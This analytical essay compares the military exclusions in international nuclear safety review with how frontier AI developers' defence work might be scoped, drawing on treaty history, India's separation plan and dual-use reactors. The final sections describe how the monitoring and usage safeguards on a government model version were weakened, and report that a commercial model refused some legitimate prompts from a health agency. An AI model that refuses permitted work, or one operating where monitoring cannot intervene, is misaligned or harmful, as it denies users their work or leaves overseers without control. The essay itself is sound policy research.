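# The military exclusion in nuclear safety review, and whether frontier AI developers can be divided the same way

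## What nuclear safety review covers and what it leaves out

International nuclear safety review covers civil power plants and leaves out weapons plants and naval reactors. The companies that train the most capable AI models also supply armed forces and intelligence services. Could an international AI safety review leave out their military work in the same way?

Nuclear safety means preventing reactor accidents and limiting their effects. It became an international matter because radioactive material crosses borders. The 1986 Chernobyl accident happened in Soviet Ukraine, but over 60% of the contaminated territory lay in Belarus, which had no nuclear power plant of its own. A Belarusian delegate gave that figure at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy (*Record of the Eighty-Second Meeting*, 1992).

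Each state regulates its own reactors, and no international body can license one or shut one down. Instead, outsiders conduct safety reviews, which examine whether a plant's construction and operation guard against accidents. Most are peer reviews by experts from other states or operators, usually by invitation and without enforcement powers. The IAEA organises many of these reviews, though it is better known for safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards inspectors count and measure uranium and plutonium but do not assess safety systems such as emergency cooling.

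A military exclusion is a rule that takes military or national security activities out of the scope of a law, treaty or review. Nuclear safety review has more than one, and they work differently.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The main treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, was adopted at a diplomatic conference in June 1994 and entered into force in October 1996. The IAEA noted in its Bulletin that year that it was the first international legal instrument to deal directly with the safety of nuclear power plants. By the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, kept until April 2026, 95 states had ratified it.

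Article 3 applies the treaty to the safety of "nuclear installations", so its scope depends on how Article 2(i) defines that term. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text* (1994) defines a nuclear installation, for each party, as "any land-based civil nuclear power plant under its jurisdiction". The definition also includes storage, handling and treatment facilities for radioactive materials that are on the same site and directly related to the operation of the plant.

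The word "land-based" excludes ships and submarines from the treaty, whoever owns them. A Russian civil icebreaker with a reactor on board is excluded, as are missile submarines.

The word "civil" excludes reactors that make plutonium for weapons, and would exclude a reactor on land that powers a military base. The Convention does not define the word. Article 2 defines only "nuclear installation", "regulatory body" and "licence". If two parties disagree about what counts as civil, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting of the parties, but the articles provide no court or arbitrator if that fails. In practice, each state classifies its own plants. When the United States sent the treaty to its Senate, the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995) described it as covering all commercial reactors licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil regulator,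 and also the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which belonged to the Department of Energy. That department also ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, so the United States evidently did not consider a reactor military just because its owner also did military work.

The phrase "power plant" excludes research reactors and most of the fuel cycle, the facilities that enrich uranium, make fuel, reprocess it after use and store the waste. Most of the excluded facilities are civil. The military exclusion is therefore one part of a generally narrow scope, and the definition achieves it without using the word "military".

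A plant leaves the treaty's scope once all its fuel has been permanently removed and safely stored and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme. The negotiators settled this at their last expert meeting, with a planned second treaty on waste in mind. Heltemes (1994), in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention*, an NRC memorandum, expected the second treaty to begin where the first stopped, without overlap.

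Nobody visits a plant under the Convention. Review runs instead on paper and talk, in a cycle of at most three years:

1. Each party writes a national report on the measures it has taken to meet each obligation (Article 5).
2. The other parties read the report and send questions, in practice mostly in writing and before the meeting.
3. The parties hold a review meeting, usually dividing into groups of countries, where each has a "reasonable opportunity" to discuss the others' reports and seek clarification (Article 20).
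4. They adopt by consensus a public summary of the issues and conclusions (Article 25). The debates themselves stay confidential (Article 27).

The IAEA serves as secretariat and was deliberately given no enforcement power. In *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a paper for the NRC's commissioners, the head of the NRC's international office recalled that some governments feared they would be in violation as soon as they signed (Stoiber, 1994). The negotiators therefore designed an "incentive" convention, which states with weak safety systems could join first and then improve under scrutiny from other members.

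Article 27 preserves each party's right under its own law to protect information, including national security information. A state can therefore withhold national security information even about a plant that is fully within scope.

### The Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste

The second treaty, the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management*, followed in 1997. It applies to spent fuel (fuel permanently removed from a reactor) from civilian reactors and to radioactive waste from civilian applications. Its military exclusion, set out in two sentences in Article 3(3), is more carefully worded than the first treaty's, perhaps because waste, unlike reactors, gets moved.

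The first excludes spent fuel and waste "within military or defence programmes", unless the state that has them declares them to be covered. The state need not explain its choice, and no other party can make the declaration for it.

The second sentence applies without any declaration. Military material comes into scope "if and when" it is transferred "permanently to and managed within exclusively civilian programmes". Both conditions must hold. A temporary loan of storage space would fail the first, and permanent transfer to a store that civilian and defence bodies manage together would, on a plain reading, fail the second. A state can therefore keep old naval fuel out of review by keeping a defence body involved in managing it, a weakness that a drafter should notice before copying the clause.

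The preamble adds that excluded military material "should be managed in accordance with the objectives stated in this Convention". A preamble creates no duty, and no one reviews whether states follow this one. Still, it commits the parties to the view that the same safety aims apply to military and civilian material, and that the exclusion concerns who may review how the material is managed. Like the earlier treaty, the Convention does not define "civilian".

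### Visits to plants and regulators

Reviewers do go on site under other arrangements, which rest on invitation and need no treaty definition of "civil". Since the 1980s the IAEA has sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to nuclear power plants at the request of the host state. A team of experienced operators and specialists spends some weeks reviewing how staff run the plant, including management, training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency preparedness. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), a later IAEA programme, examines a state's regulator and its legal framework. Its experts may watch inspectors at work in a plant, but only to assess the regulator. Host and agency agree on the scope beforehand, so a government can leave its defence regulator out.

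The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is made up of nuclear operators, who founded it in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Its teams review members' commercial nuclear stations and report to the operator in confidence. WANO does not cover navies or weapons plants.

In the IAEA's *Record of the Eighty-First Meeting* (1992), Italy's delegate said a major shortcoming of the agency's safety services was that they depended entirely on voluntary acceptance, and regretted that some states with significant nuclear programmes did not use them. The complaint concerned civil plants, and the issue hardly arises for military ones because the services were never meant for them.

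### Why the negotiators kept the scope narrow

The negotiating record does not clearly show that governments discussed military reactors at length in the early 1990s and excluded them to protect secrets.

Germany's environment minister proposed a nuclear safety convention at a conference on nuclear power safety in 1991, and the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly assembly of its member states, took up the idea that September. An expert group first met in May 1992, with 90 experts from 45 countries. By December it had not reached consensus on scope, and radioactive waste was one of the points in dispute, according to the IAEA's *The Preparation of a Nuclear Safety Convention* (1993). In the public debates, most of the argument over scope was about waste, and a smaller part was about military installations.

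In the committee debate of 22 September 1992, the delegates of Ireland, Iceland, Cuba and Mexico all opposed limiting the scope to civil plants. India's delegate gave the fullest argument, saying that dividing safety issues by peaceful or military application would be "neither logical nor desirable", and that since the draft provided for no inspections, there should be no practical or political obstacle to covering every facility. This is a good argument, because an exclusion that keeps inspectors away from secret sites serves little purpose when there are no inspections.

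The United States took the opposite side in the same debate. Its delegate wanted the treaty to begin with civil power reactors because they posed the greatest safety risk and because governments agreed most widely on how to make them safe. Other facilities, such as waste stores and research reactors, could be added later. Military facilities "should be regarded as being outside the scope of a safety convention", but the IAEA record contains no reason for excluding them. The two reasons for starting with power reactors do not explain why military facilities should stay out permanently.

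The risk argument only partly supports the military exclusion. When the U.S. Department of State repeated the argument in 1995, it cited the stored energy and the quantity of radioactive isotopes in a power plant. That is a fair reason to worry less about a submarine's smaller reactor, but a weaker reason to exclude a military reprocessing complex. One such complex in Russia had an accident in April 1993, during the talks.

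*Participation* is the best documented of the general reasons. France's delegate warned in 1992 that an overambitious convention would attract no signatories and would scare off countries afraid of never reaching the required safety levels. American officials said much the same to the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, which published its findings in *Nuclear Safety* (1993). They wanted above all to bring in the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe, where many older reactors lacked basic safety features, and they thought a treaty limited to power reactors would be quicker to agree. These recorded concerns were about states with poor civil reactors. It is very plausible that nuclear-armed states would also have stayed away from a treaty covering their weapons plants, but this is an inference.

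The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from talks on revising a treaty on liability for nuclear damage. In 1992, Argentina's delegate to those talks observed that states with non-peaceful installations opposed including them, whether or not they accepted that victims had a right to compensation. If those states would not accept military installations in a liability treaty, they were unlikely to welcome them in a treaty on safety reporting.

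Sovereignty comes up constantly in the documents as an argument against binding safety rules. Of the 24 governments whose representatives the GAO interviewed, 21 opposed binding technical standards and international enforcement, largely on the ground that safety is a national responsibility. This objection explains why the review cannot be enforced, but it applied to civil plants as much as to any others, so it cannot by itself explain why civil and military plants are treated differently.

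No delegate mentions secrecy in the statements on the treaty's scope recorded in September 1992 and September 1993, although a modern reader would expect it to be the reason for the military exclusion. Governments may well have had it in mind, since delegations do not say everything in committee. But the treaty gave them little reason to fear disclosure, as India had in effect pointed out, because no inspections were planned and Article 27 protected national security information. Later writers who give secrecy as the reason for the 1994 exclusion are inferring it from what they know of military establishments.

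Most governments wanted a broader scope. Of the GAO's 24, seven favoured covering only civil power plants, 16 favoured something broader and one was undecided. The 16 most often asked to add waste disposal, and military facilities were among the other additions mentioned. The majority gave way in mid-1993, on the understanding that work on a waste treaty would follow. In the IAEA's *Record of the Ninetieth Meeting* (1993), one delegation after another accepts the limit as a compromise. Algeria's delegate attributed the consensus "more to necessity than to conviction". Cuba still wanted all facilities covered whatever their purpose and asked that, if this proved impossible, the wording at least reflect the treaty's real scope. Mexico thought the treaty should ideally cover military as well as civil installations but could accept civil power plants as a start. The General Conference then noted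 an "emerging agreement" on civil nuclear power plants in a resolution that the IAEA published that year.

Two governments raised the issue again in 1994. At a preparatory meeting in March, India announced an amendment to bring military installations into the convention's scope. Finland proposed a milder step, a voluntary declaration committing each party to follow the relevant principles at all appropriate installations, civilian and military. The Finns noted that the nuclear-weapon states had made a similar declaration in 1986, when they joined the convention on early notification of accidents. They added that a state unwilling to make the declaration would be showing a defect in its safety culture. Both proposals appear in an NRC memorandum attached to the paper by Stoiber, along with the American response, a draft cable instructing the US delegation to prevent the reopening of basic issues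 that the expert group had settled.

The June treaty kept the word "civil" and contained no such declaration. Three years later, the Joint Convention included an opt-in that closely resembles Finland's idea, but it applies only to spent fuel and waste and leaves the choice entirely to the state.

American officials also worried about later changes to the treaty's scope. Heltemes feared that states without nuclear plants might one day make up two-thirds of the parties and vote to change it. The draft limited this danger, since an amendment would bind only those states that ratified it. But the concern shows that the officials regarded scope as more than a technical detail.

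The Convention covers power plants for documented reasons: the risk, the existing agreement on safety measures, the need for speed, and the need to bring in states with weak reactors. The United States' position on excluding military plants is also documented, but no justification for the exclusion is. The most likely explanation is that the nuclear-armed states would not have accepted a treaty without it and the other states wanted a treaty soon. Drafters who want to exclude military AI can cite the Convention as a compromise that lasted, but it offers only weak support for the claim that excluding military activity is sound safety policy.

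### Why the line could hold

The bargain was at least workable, mostly for reasons outside the treaty. Civil and military reactors usually stood on different sites. In the United States, utilities ran the power stations under NRC licences, while contractors for the Department of Energy and its predecessors ran the reactors at Hanford and Savannah River that made plutonium for weapons. Submarine reactors had a separate chain of command. A reviewer could read a report on a power station, or walk through it with an OSART team, without encountering military secrets.

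Military and civilian reactors often differed too. Reactors for weapons plutonium typically irradiate their fuel briefly, because long irradiation spoils the plutonium for bombs, while power stations leave fuel in for years to get the most heat from it. American and British submarines use compact reactors with highly enriched uranium, whereas most power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent. But the pressurised water reactor, the most common type in power stations today, grew out of the American submarine programme, and firms and engineers have since carried knowledge between military and civilian work. Only a small number of plants made both electricity and weapons material.

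The exclusion worked more because of this physical separation than because of how it was worded. A government can leave its submarine reactors out of review without weakening the review of its power stations, although people who live near the naval base lose the benefit of a review.

### How a frontier AI model is made and adapted

AI models are different because a civilian version and a military version can begin as copies of the same files. A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near the most capable level. It starts with a very large neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust those weights over weeks or months so that the network gets better at predicting text and other data. The result is the base model, which is stored as a set of files.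 The developer then adapts it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can teach the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests, or handle the vocabulary of a trade. The developer may also add standing instructions, filters, and tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each result is a model version, and one base model can have many. The public may use one version through a website while a defence ministry uses another, with different refusals and tools, on computers cut off from the internet. The two versions can behave quite differently, but because they started from the same weights, a fault that arose in the main training run can be present in both unless later training has removed it from one of them.

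## Sorting nuclear facilities that serve both civil and military purposes

A single reactor can make material for nuclear weapons while it heats a city or generates electricity. Removing the uranium fuel early yields plutonium suited to bombs, and putting lithium in the core yields tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's yield. Tritium has a half-life of about twelve years, so nuclear-armed states that use it need to keep replacing it.

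Mixed facilities are plants, companies and sites that serve both civil and military purposes. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not define "civil", so governments have had to decide for themselves how to classify these facilities. Some have treated the same reactor as civil for some purposes and military for others.

### India's separation plan

In July 2005 India agreed with the United States to separate civilian and military facilities across its entire nuclear programme, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. In return, the United States promised to seek changes to its own laws and to international trade rules so that India could take part in civil nuclear trade. India set out its method the following March in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), usually known as the separation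 plan. The plan concerns safeguards, and its criteria do not mention the risk of accidents.

The ministry admitted that sorting the facilities was awkward. It wrote that India was the only state with nuclear weapons that had not begun with a dedicated military programme. India's weapons work had grown out of research on nuclear power and remained "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". India therefore had to create a boundary between civil and military facilities, whereas a state with a separate weapons complex could have used the one it already had.

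The Indian government used three tests to decide which facilities could go on the civilian list. After separation, a facility could do no more work "of strategic significance", the government's usual term for weapons work. The overriding test was whether safeguards at the facility would harm national security. A facility that did no strategic work would still stay off the list if it stood inside "a larger hub of strategic significance". The ministry expressly rejected connection to the electricity grid as a criterion, arguing that any reactor, civilian or not, needs the grid to run smoothly.

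No outsider could apply these tests, because only the Indian government knows what would harm its weapons programme. The ministry defined a civilian facility as one that India "has determined not to be relevant to its strategic programme", and it called the exercise "solely an Indian determination".

India had 22 thermal (non-breeder) power reactors in operation or under construction. It offered to place 14 of them under safeguards in phases between 2006 and 2014, which would raise the safeguarded share of thermal capacity from 19% to 65%. Six of the 14 were already open to IAEA inspection, so the concession was smaller than it looks. Rediff's *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament* (2006), a news report on the more detailed version of the plan from May 2006, lists the eight reactors that India held back: Tarapur 3 and 4, the four at Kaiga, and the two at Kalpakkam, which India calls Madras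 1 and 2.

The hub rule probably explains the pair at Kalpakkam, where India also has two breeder reactors that it refused to place under safeguards, but it cannot explain the other six reactors on the list. Tarapur 3 and 4 share a site with Tarapur 1 and 2, which are under safeguards, and Kaiga has no publicly known weapons plant beside it. India presumably kept those six off under the broader national security test. In a brief for the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies, a think tank in New Delhi, Kumar argued that parts of the nuclear establishment wanted a large military sector mainly to preserve India's options for making weapons-usable plutonium. India's weapons-grade plutonium then came from two research reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Mumbai, so on this reading the eight power reactors were a reserve.

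The plan gives no reason for the hub rule, but a practical one may be that inspectors who visit one building see who comes and goes at the next, and their dust samples can hold particles from a neighbouring plant. India took this problem seriously at Apsara, an old research reactor at the Bhabha centre. It offered to move the reactor's French-supplied fuel core out of the centre and put it under safeguards elsewhere, which kept inspectors off the site.

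### The breeder reactors

India also kept its two breeders off the list: a small test reactor and the 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, which was then under construction. A fast breeder surrounds its core with a blanket of uranium-238, and neutrons from the core turn the uranium into plutonium-239. The operator can reuse that plutonium as fuel. It can also remove the blanket early, before less desirable isotopes build up, to obtain weapons-grade material, as The Pioneer's *India acquires capacity to operate a commercial-scale fast breeder nuclear reactor* explained when the prototype started up in 2026.

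The Indian government said it excluded the breeders because the technology was still at the research stage. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told the Parliament of India (2006) that the government did not want to place "any encumbrances" on the programme. That is a weak reason by itself, since Japan ran its prototype breeder, Monju, under IAEA safeguards. A more convincing explanation, which the government did not give, is that a breeder is a very good source of weapons plutonium.

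The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, reported that non-proliferation experts thought a plan's credibility depended on the types of facility it covered as well as their number, because some facilities and processes pose greater threats than others. Covering 14 out of 22 reactors looked good, but the plan left out the reactor of most concern. Anyone who judges an exclusion clause by the percentage of facilities that remain in scope could likewise overlook the facilities that matter most.

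The plan also used "civilian" in more than one sense. India declared nine research institutions civilian, including a mathematics institute and a cancer hospital, the Tata Memorial Centre, but described them as irrelevant to safeguards. It took the same view of three heavy water plants that it proposed to designate for civilian use. It would accept safeguards on a reprocessing plant at Tarapur in "campaign" mode. Varadarajan (2006), a journalist who followed the negotiations, explained that inspectors would cover the plant only while spent fuel was passing through it, as already happened with fuel from the Tarapur and Rajasthan reactors.

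Ten years later, Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, concluded that the plan had produced three groups of facilities (civilian with safeguards, civilian without safeguards, and military), although people often assumed there were two. They found the overlaps opaque and warned that some civilian facilities might add to the stock of unsafeguarded plutonium even while operating under parts of India's agreement with the IAEA. They recommended that India give up its options under that agreement to use safeguarded items to make unsafeguarded material, and that it put the sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards.

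One part of the separation follows a physical difference, the source of the fuel. According to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022), imported uranium goes to reactors under safeguards, and the other reactors run on uranium from Indian mines. Foreign suppliers can therefore assure themselves that their fuel does not go to the strategic side, but each tonne they supply frees a tonne of domestic uranium for use there.

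### Civil for safety, strategic for safeguards

India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety in March 2005, a year before the separation plan. It has not argued that reactors too sensitive for safeguards fall outside the Convention because they are not "civil" plants, though it could have. The foreword to the Government of India's *National Report* (2022) describes coverage of all land-based nuclear power plants, without the word "civil". The table of operating plants lists 22 units, including Kaiga 1 to 4, Madras 1 and 2, and Tarapur 3 and 4. The prototype breeder is listed among the plants under construction and commissioning.

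The version of the safeguards list in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) contains 29 facilities, 20 of them power reactors, but none of the eight and no breeder. A facility joins the list on the day the agency receives India's written notification. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018), an answer to a parliamentary question, likewise counted 14 operating reactors under safeguards and eight outside. By the capacities in the 2022 report, those eight account for 2,400 of India's 6,780 megawatts, or about 35%. Other states can question India about the safety of all these reactors, but IAEA inspectors cannot count the plutonium in the eight outside safeguards.

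The reviewers look at reactors that India will not open to safeguards. The IAEA's *Country Review Report for India* (2023) records the results of a discussion among 13 states, including Germany, Brazil and Pakistan. Its list of safety improvements includes devices at Madras 2 and Kaiga 1 and 2 that remove hydrogen after an accident, before it can explode. The group also counted the fast breeder among the units under construction. Pakistan, the state with the most obvious interest in India's plutonium, therefore took part in a safety review of these reactors.

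A safety reviewer does not need to know how much plutonium is in the spent fuel or where it goes next, so India can answer the reviewer fully and reveal little about its weapons. Its answers do help an analyst estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made, because they include the reactor's power and operating history, but India already publishes much of that information.

One plant can therefore be civil for safety and strategic for safeguards. This is the most useful finding in the Indian case for drafters. A government that refuses one kind of inspection may still accept another, and a scope clause for safety review need not take its definition of "military" from an arms control agreement.

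The evidence is limited because a review on paper does not test whether India would let foreign experts visit the eight reactors. The OSART visit described in India's 2022 report went to Rajasthan 3 and 4, which are under safeguards, and one visit is too few to show a pattern. The Convention never covered CIRUS and Dhruva, the reactors that made the weapons plutonium, because it excludes research reactors.

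The domestic regulator draws the same line for safety review. The Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) licenses all the power reactors, whether or not they are under safeguards, but has had no authority over the Bhabha centre since 2000. The prototype breeder first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026, with the board's clearance after a safety review, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026). The department added that the breeder programme "strengthens strategic capabilities" in fuel cycle technology, though the phrase may refer only to industrial self-reliance. A week later an Indian delegation of fifteen attended the Convention's tenth review meeting, according to the AERB's *India Participates in the 10th Review Meeting* (2026).

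### Reactors with two products

India's eight reactors are strategic mainly because they could serve a military purpose. Other reactors have openly made military and civil products at the same time.

| Reactors | Military product | Civil product | Safety regulator | Reported under the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Hall, England | Plutonium | Electricity, heat, steam, radioisotopes | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (civil) | Yes |
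| Chapelcross, Scotland | Plutonium, then tritium | Electricity, heat, steam, radioisotopes | Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (civil) | Yes, at least by the time it closed |
| Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, Russia | Plutonium | Heat and electricity | Atomic energy ministry, with a limited role for the civil regulator | No |
| Watts Bar, United States | Tritium | Electricity | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (civil) | Yes |
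| Civaux, France | Tritium (planned) | Electricity | Nuclear safety authority (civil) | Yes |

**Calder Hall and Chapelcross.** Queen Elizabeth II opened Calder Hall in October 1956, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom* describes it as the world's first commercial nuclear power station. It also produced plutonium. In the military phase the operators changed the fuel twice a year, so each tonne gave only 400 to 600 megawatt-days of heat, a very small amount for a power station. The UK Ministry of Defence dates plutonium production for weapons to 1956 at Calder Hall and 1958 at Chapelcross, its sister station of four reactors. One plant at Sellafield reprocessed fuel from both the military and civil programmes. The stations also supplied medical and industrial radioisotopes, steam for reprocessing, and heating for buildings, according to *Co-generation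 in the early days of nuclear power*.

The end of the military phase is hard to date. The World Nuclear Association dates it to 1964, when other facilities took over the military work. But in Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, a defence minister still called the two stations "military reactors". The government announced only in April 1995 that Britain had stopped making fissile material for explosives. In Hansard (1998), a later minister said that most of a 7.6-tonne stock of defence plutonium came from the two stations and the older Windscale Piles, but declined on security grounds to give its isotopic composition.

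The same safety laws governed Britain's "military production reactors" and its civil nuclear plants. In Hansard (1986), an MP asked about the long-term safety of the military reactors and the future supply of material for defence. The minister replied that British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned company that ran them, was responsible for safety under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, but he refused to discuss defence requirements or sources of supply.

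Whether safeguards applied to a plant depended on what it produced. After military plutonium production ended, Calder Hall operated under the safeguards of Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Chapelcross still made tritium for warheads, which the ministry gave as the reason international safeguards did not apply there.

The UK government said that its first report under the Convention covered only land-based civil plants. Its third report, from the mid-2000s, includes entries for both Calder Hall and Chapelcross among the country's nuclear power stations. Calder Hall had stopped generating in March 2003 and Chapelcross in June 2004. The entries show that a military past did not disqualify a station, but they are weaker evidence of how Britain treated Chapelcross while it was making tritium.

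Two reactors at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk, both closed cities in Siberia, made weapons-grade plutonium, and their waste heat warmed the cities and part of neighbouring Tomsk. Russia announced that it had stopped using the new plutonium in weapons in 1994, but it kept the reactors running because residents needed their heat in winter. The spent fuel corroded in storage, so the operators had to reprocess it, and they went on separating more than a tonne of unneeded plutonium a year. The United States monitored the stored plutonium under a bilateral agreement and paid for coal-fired heating plants to replace the reactors. The last Seversk reactor shut down in 2008 and the Zheleznogorsk reactor in 2010.

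The Siberian reactors were old and had no modern containment building, and American officials counted them among the most dangerous in the world. They also supplied municipal heating to the people who lived nearby. The reactors belonged to weapons combines under the atomic energy ministry, including the Seversk combine, where the reprocessing accident of April 1993 took place. Russia's reports under the Convention dealt with the stations of its civil power utility. The exclusion kept international reviewers away from the kind of reactor that most worried the Convention's founders.

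Since 2003 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, has used a commercial reactor at its Watts Bar plant to make tritium for American nuclear weapons. TVA puts lithium-bearing rods into the reactor, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. It then sends the rods to the Savannah River weapons site, where the Department of Energy extracts the tritium. A second reactor at the plant has since begun producing tritium too. Because Watts Bar has an NRC licence, the American reports under the Convention cover it like any other commercial plant.

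In 1982 Congress barred the use of "special nuclear material" from commercial reactors in nuclear explosives. That term covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not tritium, so a commercial reactor can lawfully supply the tritium gas that boosts a warhead, though not the plutonium. But foreign suppliers often sell uranium on the condition that it be used peacefully, so the department has to find fuel for Watts Bar that carries no such condition.

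The rods let more tritium escape into the reactor's cooling water than their designers had predicted, and for years TVA loaded fewer of them than it had planned. This was a safety question about a weapons component, and the NRC could address it because it still licensed the plant. If the military purpose had taken Watts Bar out of civil regulation, residents downstream would have lost the regulator just as the plant began making tritium for weapons.

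**Civaux.** In March 2024 the French armed forces ministry announced a similar plan for Civaux, a nuclear power station run by the national utility EDF. France had closed its dedicated tritium reactors at Marcoule in 2009. EDF would irradiate material containing lithium, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which makes France's warheads, would recover the tritium. French law puts secret nuclear installations in a separate category with its own defence regulator. Under the plan Civaux stays in the ordinary category, so EDF needs the civil authority's approval for the irradiation, and France continues to report on the station under the Convention.

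### Four rules for sorting

Governments sorted these facilities by site, by operator, by product and by their own declaration, often using more than one rule at a time.

India's hub rule sorts facilities by site. It excluded some that did no strategic work because of what stood next to them, and allowed whatever India was willing to move, such as Apsara's fuel. In Britain, the same rule would have excluded much civil reprocessing as well as Calder Hall, which stood beside the Sellafield plant that separated military plutonium. A site rule is easy to check because anyone can see where a fence runs, but it gives a state a reason to build new civil plants inside the fence. It also depends on physical separation, so it cannot sort civil from military work in the same building.

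Sorting by operator comes closest to explaining which plants states reported for safety. Electricity companies ran Watts Bar, Civaux and all the Indian power reactors, and a state-owned fuel company under civil licence ran Calder Hall and Chapelcross. All of these plants appear in national reports. The Siberian reactors, which were run by weapons combines, do not. The fit is imperfect, since the United States counted the Experimental Breeder Reactor II as covered even though its owner also did weapons work. Sorting by operator brought some military production under safety review, with no visible damage to secrecy at Watts Bar, but it excluded reactors that heated whole cities. It can work when civil and military activities share a building, but it requires separate organisations, so it cannot classify one that does both kinds of work on a large scale.

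A product rule classifies a facility by what it makes and for whom. It explains why Chapelcross stayed outside safeguards after Calder Hall had come under them, and why American law allowed tritium from Watts Bar but not plutonium. It is more precise than the other rules, but that precision leads to arguments over definitions, as the tritium case shows. It also requires somebody to keep the products apart. TVA can remove the lithium rods from the core and ship them away, and the reprocessing plant at Tarapur can handle safeguarded fuel and other fuel at different times. At Seversk, the same fission made the heat and the plutonium, so the operator could not separate them in space or time. A product rule has to treat such a reactor as entirely military or entirely civil.

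India puts a reactor on its safeguards list by declaring to the IAEA that it is civilian, and Singh told Parliament that India would "not be constrained in any way" in building future facilities, civilian or military. India chose to add two new reactors at Rajasthan in December 2019 and has kept the breeder off the list for twenty years. A state can also use declarations to widen a safety review, as India does by reporting on all its power reactors. Because a declaration requires no physical separation, a state can use one to sort facilities that could not be divided by fence or invoice. Other states cannot contest the result, and the Department of Atomic Energy reminded Parliament in 2018 that India's agreement has "adequate provisions" for ending safeguards at a facility.

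## Listing a frontier AI developer's ties to the military and intelligence services

To apply any of these rules to an AI developer, a drafter must first find out what the developer does for armed forces and intelligence services. For a nuclear plant, a drafter could learn much of this from the site and the operator's name. An AI developer's work is harder to trace because it may sell several model versions to a defence ministry, both directly and through other firms, for use on networks that outsiders cannot enter. A usable inventory covers contracts, model versions, networks and computing sites, staff, contract terms on use, and the government bodies that review the models. The public evidence is most complete for the United States, where lawsuits revealed much of it in 2026.

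### Contracts

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). The announcements gave few details. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives many more, based on over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

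The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting". Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may also give the companies test data for military uses and brief them on missions, threats and its plans for AI. In return, the companies report on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on Pentagon strategy, and join tabletop exercises. Google also agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI.

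One stated aim of the exchange is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That could mean refining versions made for the military or the models that everyone uses. If a Pentagon test set influenced how a developer trained its next base model, military information would have shaped a civilian product, and a reviewer who asked about the training would find that some of it was secret.

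The contracts also commit the companies to forecasting the risks of their upcoming models, so that the Pentagon can avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies. Even a weak forecast would interest a safety reviewer, because it may cover models that the public will also use. The reviewer could not see it under a scope clause that excluded every document prepared for a defence customer.

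An inventory of a developer's military and intelligence ties has to cover resellers and firms that build the model into other products, as well as direct contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, before the July 2025 award. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products or used it to make them.

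### Model versions

Claude Gov is the best-documented military version of a frontier model. According to the California court, the commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy.

The second layer protects much less on Claude Gov. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. A reviewer who tested only the commercial Claude would know little about how Claude Gov behaves with those protections reduced. The court calls the Claude Gov models "dedicated" but does not explain how much of their training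 they share with the commercial models, which is what a safety reviewer would most want to know.

A version's name does not reliably show who uses it. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including the courts and Congress. Conversely, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, so relaxed safeguards can serve disease control as well as warfare.

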